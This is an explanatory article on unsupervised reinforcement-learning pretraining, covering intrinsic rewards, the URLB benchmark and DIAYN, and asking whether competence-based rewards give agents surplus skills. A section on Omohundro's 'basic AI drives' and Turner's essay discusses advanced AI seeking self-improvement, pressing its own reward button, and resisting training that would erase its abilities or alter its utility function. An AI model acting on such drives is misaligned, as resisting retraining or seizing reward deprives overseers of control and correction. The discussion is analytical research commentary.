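# Does competence-based pretraining give agents skills beyond what their later tasks need?

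## Training an agent before it has a task

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Usually a designer writes the reward for one task, and the agent learns that task and little else. Unsupervised pretraining adds an earlier stage, in which the agent spends a long time in its environment without a task. During this stage it learns from an intrinsic reward, which it computes from its own experience. For example, it might earn reward whenever something happens that it failed to predict. Afterward, the agent is given what researchers call downstream tasks, each with its own reward.

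Pretraining is meant to reduce the training an agent needs for each new task. Laskin and Yarats (2022), in *The unsupervised reinforcement learning benchmark*, estimated that agents like the Go-playing program AlphaGo would need billions of training steps for each new task, because they cannot reuse what they already know. Language and vision models had avoided this problem by learning from unlabelled data first and then adapting to particular tasks. Robotics researchers had a similar hope for intrinsic rewards, which *Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance, and Achievement Goal Types* describes as a way to make an agent learn skills that have no use yet but may have one later.

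Researchers commonly sort intrinsic rewards into three families. Knowledge-based methods reward the agent for encountering things it can't yet predict, data-based methods for visiting a wide range of states, and competence-based methods for acquiring skills. A reward for acquiring skills doesn't specify which ones the downstream tasks will need, so an agent might finish pretraining with many more skills than those tasks require. Whether it does, and what happens to the extra skills, depends on how these agents learn and on what "competence" means, which has changed over the years.

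### States, actions and returns

The walker, a simulated two-legged figure that can move only in a vertical plane, is a standard test body. It is one of three simulated bodies in the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark, or URLB (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021), which has twelve tasks. The walker's environment consists of its body, the ground and the simulated physics. A state, $s$, describes that environment at one moment, for example by the positions and speeds of the limbs. At every time step the agent chooses an action, $a$, which for the walker is a set of forces at the joints, and the simulator returns the next state. If there is a task, the simulator also returns a reward, $r$, which for running might grow with forward speed. The agent chooses actions using a rule called its policy, $\pi$, which is a neural network in all the work discussed here.

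The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Laskin and colleagues set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.99, so a reward a hundred steps away is worth about 37 per cent of an immediate one.

Their agents learn with two networks. The actor is the policy itself. The critic, $Q(s,a)$, estimates the return that would follow if the agent took action $a$ in state $s$ and then carried on with its present policy. The agent stores its experience in a memory, the replay buffer, and repeatedly draws samples from it. For each sample the critic changes so as to shrink the squared error

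$$\big(Q(s_t,a_t) - r_t - \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1}, \pi(s_{t+1}))\big)^2,$$

which is the gap between its old estimate and a better-informed one that includes the reward just received. The actor then shifts towards actions with higher estimates from the critic. When the agent has only camera images to go on, a further network, the encoder, first compresses each image into a short list of numbers.

Neither update depends on where $r$ came from, so the same algorithm will maximise $r$ whether a designer supplies it or the agent computes it. Laskin and colleagues could therefore build eight pretraining methods on one learning algorithm, varying only the intrinsic reward.

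### Pretraining and fine-tuning

In URLB, the agent first trains for up to two million steps on its intrinsic reward. The experimenters save copies of its networks at 100,000, 500,000, one million and two million steps. They then fine-tune the agent, which means training it further on a downstream task's reward. For each task, they load the saved actor, critic and encoder, empty the replay buffer, and train for another 100,000 steps. Emptying the buffer removes the record of the agent's earlier experience, so the agent carries over only what its networks hold. All four tasks for a given body start from the same pretrained networks.

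Laskin and colleagues' evaluation favours pretraining by design, because they allow unlimited interaction without a task reward, don't count it against the agent, and measure only how well the agent does after the short second phase. *Unsupervised Learning for RL*, a conference tutorial by Srinivas and Abbeel (2021), lists several other things to measure: whether an agent does well on a new task with no further training (zero-shot use), reaches goals on request, has a diverse set of skills, leaves behind a good data set, or has learned an accurate model of how the environment behaves. The tutorial lists fine-tuning speed separately from skill diversity. A fine-tuning score alone doesn't show how many skills an agent has, since an agent could adapt quickly to running while knowing little else, or adapt slowly despite knowing a hundred ways to move.

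Srinivas and Abbeel also distinguished pretraining from exploration, in which the agent has the task reward from the start and maximises $r_{\text{task}} + \lambda r_{\text{intrinsic}}$, where $\lambda$ weights the intrinsic reward. Both use many of the same intrinsic rewards, but pretraining has no task reward to steer the agent towards behaviour useful for the task.

### Entropy and mutual information

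The data-based and competence-based families borrow two quantities from information theory. Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable $x$ that takes different values with probabilities $p(x)$,

$$H(x) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x),$$

in units of bits. Suppose an agent lives in a house with four rooms, A to D, and the state is simply the room it is in. If it spends a quarter of its time in each, the entropy of the state is 2 bits: someone looking for it would need two yes-or-no questions. If it spends half its time in A, a quarter in B and an eighth in each of C and D, the entropy falls to 1.75 bits. If it never leaves A, the entropy is zero.

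Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Give the agent a skill vector $z$, an extra input to the policy that stays fixed for a while, so that the policy can behave differently under different values of $z$. Each resulting way of behaving is a skill. The mutual information between skills and states is

$$I(s;z) = H(z) - H(z|s) = H(s) - H(s|z),$$

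where $H(z|s)$ is the uncertainty about the skill that remains, on average, once one has seen the state, and $H(s|z)$ the uncertainty about the state once one knows the skill. The two expressions are always equal. Now let the agent have two skills and pick between them with a fair coin, so that $H(z)$ is 1 bit:

| What the two skills do | Entropy of the room | Entropy of the room, given the skill | Mutual information |
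|---|---|---|---|
| Both wander evenly through all four rooms | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| One divides its time between A and B, the other between C and D | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| One stays in A, the other in B | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| One spends ¾ of its time in A and ¼ in B, the other the reverse | 1 bit | 0.81 bits | 0.19 bits |

Mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit in two rows of the table, although the agent uses the whole house in one and only half of it in the other. It depends on how well the skills can be told apart by their rooms, not on how much of the house they reach.

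### Three families of intrinsic reward

A walker's state consists of continuous numbers, so an algorithm can't count visits to each state as it could count visits to rooms. All three families therefore need a learned or approximate measure, and much of the difference between algorithms is in which measure they use. Below, $\phi(s)$ is the encoded state.

Knowledge-based methods train a model of the environment alongside the policy and reward the agent where the model does badly. In the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) a network $g$ predicts the next encoded state from the current one and the action, and the reward is proportional to its squared error:

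$$r_t \propto \lVert g(\phi(s_t),a_t) - \phi(s_{t+1})\rVert^2.$$

The first time a walker topples backwards, the model predicts the result poorly and the reward is high. After a few hundred falls the model predicts them well, the reward fades, and the agent earns more by trying something else. This method fails when outcomes are random. Srinivas and Abbeel remark that an agent that finds a pair of dice can roll them forever and keep collecting reward, since practice never makes the outcome predictable. Disagreement, another algorithm of this family, trains several such models (five in URLB) and rewards the variance among their predictions. With enough rolls the models settle on the same average forecast, so the variance and the reward fall even though each roll remains unpredictable. Random Network Distillation (RND) trains a network to reproduce the output of another network with fixed random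 weights, rather than to predict the future. The reward is the mismatch between the two outputs, which tends to be large in states the agent has seldom seen.

Data-based methods aim at a high entropy of visited states. Active Pre-Training (APT) estimates it from distances: the agent compares its current encoded state with a random sample of past ones, finds the $K$ nearest, and earns

$$r_t \propto \sum_{j=1}^{K}\log\lVert \phi(s_t)-\phi(s_j)\rVert.$$

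A state far from its neighbours lies in a rarely visited region. For example, suppose the reward is the base-2 logarithm of the distance to the nearest neighbour, and four states lie at positions 0, 1, 2 and 10 on a line. The state at 10 is 8 away from its nearest neighbour and earns 3, while each of the others has a neighbour at distance 1 and earns 0. ProtoRL works in the same way, but it first groups past states into clusters and measures distance to the cluster centres. Laskin and colleagues used 512 centres.

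The competence-based family rewards mutual information between skills and states. Its best-known member, DIAYN (short for "Diversity is all you need"), draws a skill $z$ at random and trains a discriminator, a network $q(z|s)$ that estimates from a state which skill produced it. The reward is

$$r_t = \log q(z|s_t) - \log p(z),$$

where $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing that skill. The last row of the table shows the connection with mutual information. A well-trained discriminator that sees the agent in A gives the skill that favours A a probability of ¾. While that skill runs, the agent earns $\log_2 ¾ + 1$, or about 0.58, in A, and $\log_2 ¼ + 1 = -1$ in B. Weighted by the time it spends in each room, the average is 0.19, exactly the mutual information. The agent can raise it by keeping each skill to its own room.

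DIAYN uses the form $H(z) - H(z|s)$. Active Pretraining with Successor Features (APS) uses the other form, $H(s) - H(s|z)$, and adds APT's nearest-neighbour reward to a term for how predictable the state is given the skill. State Marginal Matching (SMM) rewards states that are likely under a chosen target distribution, that the current skill has rarely visited, and that make the current skill easy to identify. APS and SMM therefore directly reward the agent for spreading out across states, which plain DIAYN does not.

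Some methods don't fit neatly into one family. Srinivas and Abbeel treated RND as a way of counting visits and so classed it as data-based, along with APS, whereas Laskin and colleagues classed RND as knowledge-based and APS as competence-based. SMM also has a version without skills. Any average over a family therefore depends a little on how methods are classified. The families differ more clearly in what pretraining produces. In URLB, the knowledge-based and data-based methods produce a single policy with no skill input, while the competence-based methods produce a policy whose behaviour changes with a skill input $z$, so an experimenter can examine its skills one by one. Eysenbach (2025), who introduced DIAYN with colleagues in 2018, describes the aim of such work in *RLDM 2025 Tutorial on Self-Supervised RL* as a set of skills that covers the large space of possible behaviours. That aim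 is the reason to expect more skills than any short list of tasks would use.

### Two meanings of "competence-based"

The word "competence" came into this field from psychology. From the 1950s on, some psychologists argued that people act partly to feel effective, that is, to have control over objects, other people and themselves. In *What is intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007) used this and rival theories to classify rewards that a robot could compute, and separated knowledge-based from competence-based motivation. The formulas are easiest to follow in their 2008 companion paper, *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, which also describes a "morphological" class of rewards for patterns across the robot's sensors at a single moment, such as many channels changing together.

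For Oudeyer and Kaplan competence concerned goals. The robot sets itself a goal $g$, some configuration of its sensors and motors, tries to reach it within a time limit, and then measures the distance $d$ between the goal and what it achieved. They proposed two main rewards. One is proportional to $d$ and sends the robot to whatever it does worst. The other pays for progress:

$$r = C\,\big(d_{\text{earlier}} - d_{\text{now}}\big),$$

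with $C$ a constant. A robot that used to miss its target by 10 centimetres and now misses by 4 earns $6C$. A goal it has mastered earns nothing, and neither does a hopeless one. Oudeyer and Kaplan thought progress the better model of the human liking for challenges that are neither too easy nor too hard. They kept competence apart from knowledge because predicting what will happen can have little to do with being able to change it. At the time they regarded competence-based rewards as nearly unexplored, and left open how well any of the classes would drive the learning of reusable skills.

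Srinivas and Abbeel cited Oudeyer and Kaplan's 2007 typology in their tutorial but used a different division into knowledge, competence and data, which they noted was not the only possible one. Their division has no morphological class, and its data-based family fits rewards for rare events, which Oudeyer and Kaplan had counted as knowledge-based. The larger change was to competence, which Srinivas and Abbeel formalised through empowerment, the most information that an agent's choice of actions can carry into what it later senses. A robot whose action sequences can bring it reliably to any of four distinguishable places has an empowerment of 2 bits, and a jammed robot has none. On their account, an agent is fully competent when its policy achieves all the empowerment its environment offers, with mutual information between skills and behaviour as a practical substitute. Oudeyer and Kaplan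 had also listed empowerment, but as a knowledge-based reward, so the methods now called "competence-based" descend from a measure that the original typology classified differently.

The tutorial's competence category still included a goal-based method, asymmetric self-play. In this method, one policy, Alice, reaches a state, and a second, Bob, must reach it too. Alice earns more reward the longer Bob takes compared with her, and Bob earns more the faster he is. Laskin and colleagues took their three labels from the tutorial, but they chose DIAYN, SMM and APS to represent competence, all based on mutual information.

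An agent can be competent in one of these senses and not the other. Srinivas and Abbeel imagined a simulated humanoid that keeps finding new poses on the floor but never stands up. If a discriminator can tell the poses apart, the humanoid is highly competent in the sense of having distinguishable skills. If standing is one of its self-set goals, it has made no progress on that goal and earns no reward for it. Unlike progress on a goal, distinguishability doesn't depend on a standard of success, so different ways of falling over can count as separate skills.

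"Competence-based" is still used in both senses. In research on people and robots, it refers to goals. *Intrinsic Motivations Drive Learning of Eye Movements*, an experiment with human adults, ties competence to the chance of achieving a goal, and *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (2025) observes that formal models of competence tend to assume that a reward function can define any goal. In the benchmark comparisons of the three families, the term refers to mutual information between skills and states. A poor result in those comparisons is evidence against rewarding distinguishable skills, but it doesn't test rewards for progress on goals the agent sets itself.

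## What counts as a surplus skill, and why a competence reward might produce one

Researchers usually describe the aim of skill discovery as a diverse set of useful skills, which doesn't separate skills that the later tasks need from skills that go beyond them. The definition of a surplus skill used here is therefore not taken from the literature and is meant only for this question.

It depends on three choices that an experimenter makes in advance: a set of test tasks, an adaptation budget (the number of training steps the agent gets on each test task), and a wider pool of tasks outside the test set. Let $Z$ be the agent's skills and $J(Z)$ its average score on the test tasks once the budget has run out. A skill $z$ is needed if removing it lowers that score:

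$$J(Z \setminus \{z\}) < J(Z).$$

A skill is surplus if the agent performs it reliably, removing it does not lower the score, and some task in the wider pool would reward it.

### Four corners and one test

In a toy example, an agent starts each attempt in the centre of a five-by-five grid and has four steps, each of which moves it to a neighbouring square or leaves it in place. Pretraining has given it four skills, each of which goes straight to a different corner. The only test task gives a reward of 1 for ending in the north-east corner, and the agent gets four practice attempts. It tries each skill once, finds the one that is rewarded, and scores 1 from then on.

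If the agent can't use its north-east skill, its score drops to nearly zero, so that skill is needed. The other three skills never earn anything, and four attempts are too few to relearn the route because a random sequence of four steps has only a 6 in 625 chance of ending in the north-east corner. Barring the south-west skill instead doesn't change its score. If the wider pool includes a task for each corner, the agent has one needed skill and three surplus ones.

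The number of surplus skills depends on the test set. If the agent had to reach all four corners, it would have no surplus. URLB has a similar set of tasks for its third body, a simulated robot arm called Jaco, which must reach the top left, top right, bottom left and bottom right. An arm that could reach only those four places would have no surplus on URLB, but it would have three surplus skills on a benchmark that kept only one of the tasks.

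The amount of practice allowed on the later task matters as much. With 100,000 steps, the agent could learn the north-east route from scratch, so barring that skill would not hurt its performance, and no skill would count as needed. With a single practice attempt, extra skills make the agent less likely to find the right one. An agent with four skills tries one, guesses among the other three if it fails, and ends up with the right skill half the time. Without the south-west skill, it would end up with the right one two times in three.

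Removing a skill is simple when the agent has a short list of them, since the experimenter only has to forbid one value of $z$. But all the skills share one network, so whatever it learned while practising the forbidden skill remains and may help the others. A stricter test would be to pretrain a second agent that never practises the skill, which would require another full round of pretraining.

### Distinct, reliable, far-reaching and relevant

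Claims about "diverse skills" can run together four properties that come apart easily on the grid.

Distinctness is how well an observer can tell the skills apart. Suppose the four skills led only to the squares directly beside the centre. The final square would still identify the skill every time, so the mutual information between skill and final square would be 2 bits, the same as for the corners. But these skills would cover only 5 of the 25 squares, while four corner skills that take separate routes cover 17. Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, describe a real example in which DIAYN taught Ant, a simulated four-legged body, to take up various postures while staying in place.

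Reliability is how consistently a skill produces the same result. Suppose each skill ended at random on one of the four squares in its own quarter of the grid. An observer could still identify the skill from the final square, which again gives 2 bits, but each skill would reach its corner in only one attempt out of four. Reliability also depends on the starting state. Park and colleagues note that DIAYN-like methods can reach a single goal from the initial state without further training, but that their discriminators may work poorly from unfamiliar starting states. A skill that works only from the centre of the grid is of little use to an agent at the wall, so reliability should be measured from the states in which a task might require the skill.

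An agent that wandered at random would eventually visit every square, so it would have full coverage but no reliable skills. A skill's relevance depends only on the task. The south-west skill, for example, is distinct, reliable and far-reaching, but it does not help on the north-east test.

A surplus skill must be reliable and relevant to some task outside the test set. High mutual information doesn't guarantee either, so a high competence reward is at best indirect evidence that an agent has surplus skills.

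### Hard cases

The humanoid that keeps finding new poses on the floor is the most awkward case for the definition. Its poses may be reliable, and removing one would not make it run any worse. Whether a pose is surplus then depends on the wider pool of tasks, and someone can always write a reward for it, such as 1 point whenever every joint is within a few degrees of pose 17. If the pool included every possible reward, each reliable pose would count, and a humanoid that couldn't stand up would have a huge surplus. The experimenter therefore has to choose the pool before looking at the skills, and by an independent standard, such as the tasks other researchers have set for the same body. People can still disagree about which skills are useful by disputing the choice of pool, and a reader who finds it too generous can fairly reject the count.

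Duplicate skills cause a different problem. If two skills both lead to the north-east corner, the agent can lose either one without a drop in score, but not both. Removing them one at a time would therefore make neither look needed. The remedy is to group skills with nearly the same state occupancy (the share of time spent in each state) and remove each group together. Chang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, report that METRA, a recent method that rewards skills for reaching states many time steps apart, often learns clusters of skills that differ only slightly in direction. Counting skill vectors would badly overstate what such an agent can do.

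Chang and colleagues also treat walking north and walking east as versions of one behaviour, because Ant's body looks the same after a quarter turn. Their method builds this symmetry into the policy, so a skill learned in one heading carries over to the others when the skill vector rotates. Although the agent learns these headings as one skill, it is better to count them as separate skills when measuring surplus, because a task can reward one heading and not another.

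Some skills matter only as steps to others. If a locked door blocks the north-east corner and only one skill opens it, that skill is needed, because the score collapses without it even though no task rewards opening the door. A walker's ability to stand is less clear-cut. The walker may have had to stand before it could learn to run, but if its finished running skill includes getting up off the ground, it no longer needs a separate standing skill for a running test. The definition applies to the finished agent, so a skill that was indispensable during pretraining can be surplus afterwards.

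Finally, an agent may have a skill that no search within the budget can find. For example, some value of $z$ might send it to the south-west corner, but the search never finds that value. Such a skill still counts as surplus here, because it would earn reward on the pool task if the experimenter supplied the right $z$. An agent could therefore have a large surplus that never affects what it does.

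### Which measures could detect a surplus

Four measures are candidates, and they differ in how directly they bear on the definition.

| Measure | Procedure | Can it detect surplus? |
|---|---|---|
| State coverage | Run a sample of skills and count the regions they visit | Partly: it can show reach beyond the test tasks, but not reliability |
| Goal reaching | Name target states and check whether the agent gets to them | Yes, for skills that consist in reaching a state, if some targets lie outside the test set |
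| Score after fine-tuning | Train on each test task until the budget runs out | No |
| Zero-shot score on many rewards | Choose a pretrained skill for each reward, without further training | Yes, within the range of rewards tried |

The score after fine-tuning can't detect surplus skills because, by definition, removing a surplus skill doesn't lower that score. URLB tests its walker on standing, walking, flipping and running, so a walker that could also crawl and hop would get no credit for either. Laskin and colleagues had sound practical reasons for using this score in a benchmark of adaptation speed. They wanted a measure that suited every kind of pretraining. They thought the diversity of an agent's data was hard to measure in a general way, and that goal reaching was too closely tied to agents that accept goals as inputs.

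Coverage can miss surplus skills. Chang and colleagues ran 48 randomly drawn skills and recorded the fraction of grid cells that Ant visited. To leave out "irrelevant areas", they counted only cells within 30 units of the origin along each axis, the farthest that their downstream tasks could take it. A skill that carried Ant 100 units away would score no better than one that stopped at the boundary. The limit makes sense for finding out whether pretraining prepares an agent for those tasks, which was their purpose, but it excludes any surplus that consists in going farther. Counting positions without a limit would still miss a jump or a roll on the spot, and it would reward aimless wandering.

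Goal reaching measures reliability, because the experimenter can repeat a goal and count the successes. It also tests whether the agent can retrieve the skill. In LSD, Park and colleagues' method, the agent learns a state encoding $\phi$ in which each skill vector corresponds to a direction of travel. To send the agent from $s$ to a goal $g$, the experimenter selects the skill that points from $\phi(s)$ towards $\phi(g)$. If an agent reliably reached goals far outside the test set, that would be good evidence of surplus. The measure applies less well to skills defined by how the agent moves, since an agent can reach the same spot by walking or running.

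Rewards can describe how an agent moves as well as where it ends up, so the zero-shot score on many rewards is the closest match to the definition of a surplus skill. With ten skills and fifty rewards, the experimenter would fill a table of 500 returns. A reliable skill would be surplus if it did well on a reward outside the test set and the agent could lose it without doing worse on the test set. The score measures what skills the agent has if the experimenter runs all ten and keeps the best, but it measures what skills the agent can use if the agent has to choose for itself.

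Counting skills would favour competence-based pretraining by definition, because a knowledge-based or data-based agent has no skill input and so counts as having a single skill, however versatile it might prove after a little training. A fair comparison needs an outcome that every family of pretraining can produce, such as scores on tasks from the wider pool after the same amount of training.

### From self-improvement to surplus skills

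The idea that an agent would keep gaining abilities, either for their own sake or in pursuit of almost any other goal, has a well-known precedent in arguments about far more advanced systems. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", including one to improve themselves. By "drives" he meant tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) explains the drive to self-improve. He uses "intelligent system" to mean one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever that goal is. Such a system can change its own software and hardware. A better algorithm or a faster rate of learning helps with everything it does from then on, so almost any goal gives it a reason to improve itself.

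This doesn't yet predict surplus skills. Omohundro's example is a chess-playing robot, which has reason to seek improvements that help it win at chess. He also listed a drive to use resources efficiently, which would be a reason not to keep unused abilities that take up space. In the talk he allowed that a system might even delete parts of its utility function, the numerical statement of what it prefers, if storing them took a lot of resources and it expected not to need them. By the same reasoning, a chess robot might discard an ability to play draughts. An agent that was unsure what it would have to do next would have more reason to keep spare abilities, but that uncertainty is an added assumption. The reasoning is also disputed as an account of AI motivations, its original subject. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, looked for weaknesses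 in it from four directions.

A competence reward seems to supply what is missing, because it pays for a new skill whether or not a later task will need it. The case for surplus then rests on three premises:

1. The reward keeps paying for new skills after the agent has those that the test tasks need.
2. The agent performs the new skills reliably, and they go beyond what the test tasks need.
3. The skills persist through later training, and the agent can retrieve them when a task calls for them.

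If all three hold, the agent ends up with usable skills that its test tasks never required. Each can fail while the others hold. For example, a reward for distinguishable skills reaches its maximum once the discriminator can identify every skill, so it may stop encouraging new learning early. An agent could also keep collecting reward for slight variations in posture, or learn many good skills and lose them as soon as it trains on a task.

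The second premise is easy to satisfy in a weak form. An agent that could do URLB's four tasks for its body and one more from the wider pool would already have a surplus. Theory only partly supports the more interesting claim, that the surplus is broad. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, showed that maximising mutual information does not produce an optimal skill for every reward. It does give the agent the starting point with the smallest regret (the shortfall from the return it could have earned) when an adversary chooses the reward, assuming the agent adapts in a particular way. Such a starting point is valuable for learning many tasks, but it doesn't mean the agent already has a skill for each of them.

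### An agent that learns from a competence reward and an agent that wants competence

Omohundro's systems choose to improve themselves in order to achieve their goals, whereas a walker trained with DIAYN's reward improves without making that choice. The learning algorithm changes the walker's networks to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The walker may not end up with a goal of its own, let alone the goal of being competent.

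Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, drew this distinction for reinforcement learning generally. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. He imagines a person who presses a button to reward an agent each time it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led the agent to do so, such as recognising trash and reaching for it. If the agent later works out what the button does, it could press the button itself. Turner expects it to carry on with the trash, because nothing in its training has strengthened a tendency to seek the button.

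Critics of the essay replied that training selects policies by how much reward they collect, so a policy that chose actions because it expected them to bring reward should eventually beat one that only pursued the task. Turner had anticipated a version of this objection. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects as for seeking reward. He also pointed out that evolution selected animals for reproductive fitness without producing animals that pursue fitness itself. The critics answered that the task and the reward have to match exactly, because wherever they differ during training, the policy that follows the reward gains an advantage.

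The dispute is partly about which algorithms the claim covers. In a September 2023 note, Turner limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly instead of planning with a learned model of the world. He accepted that some other algorithm might produce reward optimizers. The URLB agents are a borderline case. They don't plan with a model, but their actor learns from a critic that estimates future reward. The critic is used only in training, and the actor alone chooses the agent's actions.

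There is a simpler reason to doubt that these agents have competence as a goal. A DIAYN policy receives the current state and a skill vector that the training procedure draws at random. Neither input shows how many skills the agent has or which ones it lacks, so the policy cannot act on a wish for more. One could check this on the grid by opening a new room and switching off the intrinsic reward. An agent with competence as its goal would go in and practise, while one that had merely learned from a competence reward would keep walking to the corner its skill vector specifies.

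Omohundro's argument is therefore only an analogy for agents of this kind, and the case for surplus skills has to rest on what agents learn from the reward. The difference matters most for whether skills persist. An agent that valued its competence would have a reason to rehearse unused skills and to resist training that might erase them, much as Omohundro expected advanced systems to protect their utility functions. A walker has no such reason, and once fine-tuning replaces the intrinsic reward with a reward for running, it isn't rewarded for keeping the ability to crawl. Whether that ability survives depends on how the updates for running change the network that both skills share.

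## What a reward for distinguishable skills teaches

Whether a competence reward keeps encouraging new skills, and whether those skills are any good, depends on what the agent must do to earn it. The best-documented case is DIAYN. *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) examined DIAYN's skills individually, and later theorists worked out what an agent would learn if it could maximise mutual information exactly.

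### DIAYN step by step

The experimenter first fixes the number of skills, for example 50. Each episode, an attempt of at most 1,000 steps, then goes as follows:

1. The training procedure draws a skill $z$, with the same chance for each, and keeps it for the whole episode.
2. The agent acts under that skill.
3. At every step, the discriminator assigns a probability to each skill on the basis of the current state. The agent earns $\log q(z|s) - \log p(z)$, which is high if the discriminator gives the true skill a high probability.
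4. The learning algorithm shifts the policy towards behaviour that earned more, and shifts the discriminator towards the right answer.

At first the skills behave much alike, so the discriminator's predictions are little better than chance. Suppose skill 7 drifts left slightly more often than the others. The discriminator learns this difference, so skill 7 gets more reward on the left, and further training moves it farther left. The policy and the discriminator both do better when the skills are easier to tell apart, whereas in asymmetric self-play Alice gains when Bob struggles.

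The discriminator takes states, not actions, as input because some actions have no visible effect. For example, an observer can't tell how hard a robot arm is gripping a cup if the cup doesn't move.

DIAYN also has an ingredient that the reward formula leaves out. Its learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, adds a bonus for choosing actions at random, to which Eysenbach and colleagues gave a weight of 0.1. Without that weight, the full objective is

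$$H(z) - H(z|s) + H(a|s,z),$$

where the last term is the entropy of the agent's actions, given the state and the skill. The agent should therefore act as randomly as it can while remaining recognisable. Two skills that occupy neighbouring regions will stray into each other's territory if they act randomly, so the bonus pushes them apart. In a test with a point moving around a box, a small bonus produced skills that travelled far in different directions but left much of the box unvisited. A larger bonus spread them out more, and a still larger one made them hard to tell apart.

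URLB's version of DIAYN lacks this bonus. URLB's methods share a learning algorithm whose actor picks a single action in each state, which reduces the full objective to plain mutual information. Results from URLB therefore don't test every part of the original method.

### Running, flipping and falling over

Eysenbach and colleagues trained DIAYN on several simulated bodies without a task reward. Half-cheetah, a runner confined to a vertical plane, learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, to do flips and to fall over. Hopper, which has one leg, learned to balance, to hop in both directions and to dive. Ant learned to jump, to rotate in place, to flip onto its back and to walk along many curved paths, but never in a straight line.

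Nobody had asked for any of these behaviours. If the only test task were running forwards, backflips and backward running would be good candidates for surplus skills. The researchers also scored every skill on three rewards, for running, jumping and moving away from the start, and found some that did well on each. A single policy trained with VIME, an exploration bonus, did poorly on all three.

The scores on standard tasks are harder to interpret. Some hopper skills scored at least 1,000 points on the hopping task, where algorithms trained directly on it typically score between 1,000 and 3,000. But in some of those skills, the hopper only stood still for the whole episode. Most of the ant's skills scored below 1,000, about what an untrained ant gets for doing nothing, because the task gives a bonus for staying alive and subtracts points for effort.

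The designer's rule that an episode ends when Hopper falls also favoured balance, even though no task reward did. DIAYN's reward is positive whenever the discriminator does better than chance, so a hopper that stays up can collect it for longer. Eysenbach and colleagues kept the constant term $-\log p(z)$ partly for this reason, since without it the agent would do best to end each episode quickly.

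A different diversity objective has produced similar behaviour. *Harnessing Distribution Ratio Estimators for Learning Agents with Quality and Diversity* (2020) describes a group of separate policies trained only to differ from one another, on Hopper and a two-legged walker, with the task reward set to zero. The policies still learned to hop and walk. Neither experiment measured how often a skill works from unfamiliar starting states, so there is better evidence that the skills vary than that they work reliably.

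### Where DIAYN came from

The idea of learning skills by guessing them goes back to *Variational Intrinsic Control* (VIC), by Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016). In VIC, the agent follows a skill, called an option, until it chooses to stop, and a network guesses the option from the starting and final states. Earlier researchers had mostly looked for a few options that would help with a particular task. Gregor and colleagues wanted as many as the agent could find, whatever its later tasks. They were therefore seeking something close to a surplus, because they thought general control of an environment would help with many tasks.

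The method worked in a small grid world, where the agent learned to finish each of its 30 options in a different part of the grid, even though the environment knocked it in a random direction on a fifth of its steps. But when Gregor and colleagues replaced the method's linear functions with neural networks, it worked only if they trained the policy with the reward fixed and then adjusted the reward with the policy fixed.

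They also found that the reward can discourage exploration. An agent that reaches a new place may have found a new option, but the guessing network hasn't been trained on that place and will probably guess wrong, so the agent earns little reward there and learns to stay away. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022), a comparison of methods descended from VIC, likewise describes the reward as a noisy signal that makes training unstable.

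Gregor and colleagues responded with a second algorithm that has no fixed list of options and instead treats the agent's sequence of action choices as the option. In a six-by-six grid with three movable blocks, the agent first learned to go to different places and then to push the blocks. After training, its 15-step trajectories could end in about 1,200 distinguishable states. Although the environment was tiny, this is a clear case of an agent moving on to new abilities after mastering simpler ones.

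DIAYN went back to an explicit list of skills. Besides adding the bonus for random actions, it changed VIC in two ways. Its discriminator evaluates every state, not only the last, which gives the agent more frequent feedback. It also keeps all skills equally likely, whereas VIC learns to choose the more successful skills more often. Eysenbach and colleagues found that VIC's approach gives the other skills too little practice. When they let the probabilities change in a version of DIAYN with 50 skills, the effective number of skills in use fell about tenfold.

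### The ceiling on the reward

With 16 equally likely skills, $-\log p(z)$ is $\ln 16$, or about 2.77 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which equals 4 bits. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the agent can't receive a reward higher than this at any step.

| Probability the discriminator gives the true skill | Reward for the step, in nats |
|---|---|
| 1% | −1.83 |
| 6.25% (pure chance) | 0 |
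| 50% | 2.08 |
| 95% | 2.72 |
| 100% | 2.77 |

When the discriminator is 95 per cent confident about which skill the agent is using, the agent already receives 98 per cent of the maximum reward. It continues to collect that reward at every step, and changing its behaviour could earn it little more. If it moves to an unfamiliar state where the discriminator can only guess, the reward drops from 2.72 to 0 until the discriminator has learned to recognise that state.

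The formula has no term for what a skill accomplishes. Sixteen poses on the floor receive the same reward as sixteen gaits if each is recognisable at 95 per cent. Poses may even have an advantage, because the discriminator classifies one state at a time. Two gaits can pass through the same position in mid-stride, whereas a walker that holds a pose looks the same at every step. A pose also takes little time to reach, so the walker becomes recognisable early in the episode.

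Each doubling of the number of skills raises the maximum reward by only 0.69 nats. The experimenter sets the number of skills in advance, so an agent with 16 skills can't add a seventeenth, even once all 16 are recognisable.

It is less clear how soon real agents reach this point. When Eysenbach and colleagues trained 20 skills on half-cheetah, the discriminator's success was still rising late in training, so the agents could still earn more reward. But they could do so by making existing skills easier to recognise, without necessarily learning to do anything new.

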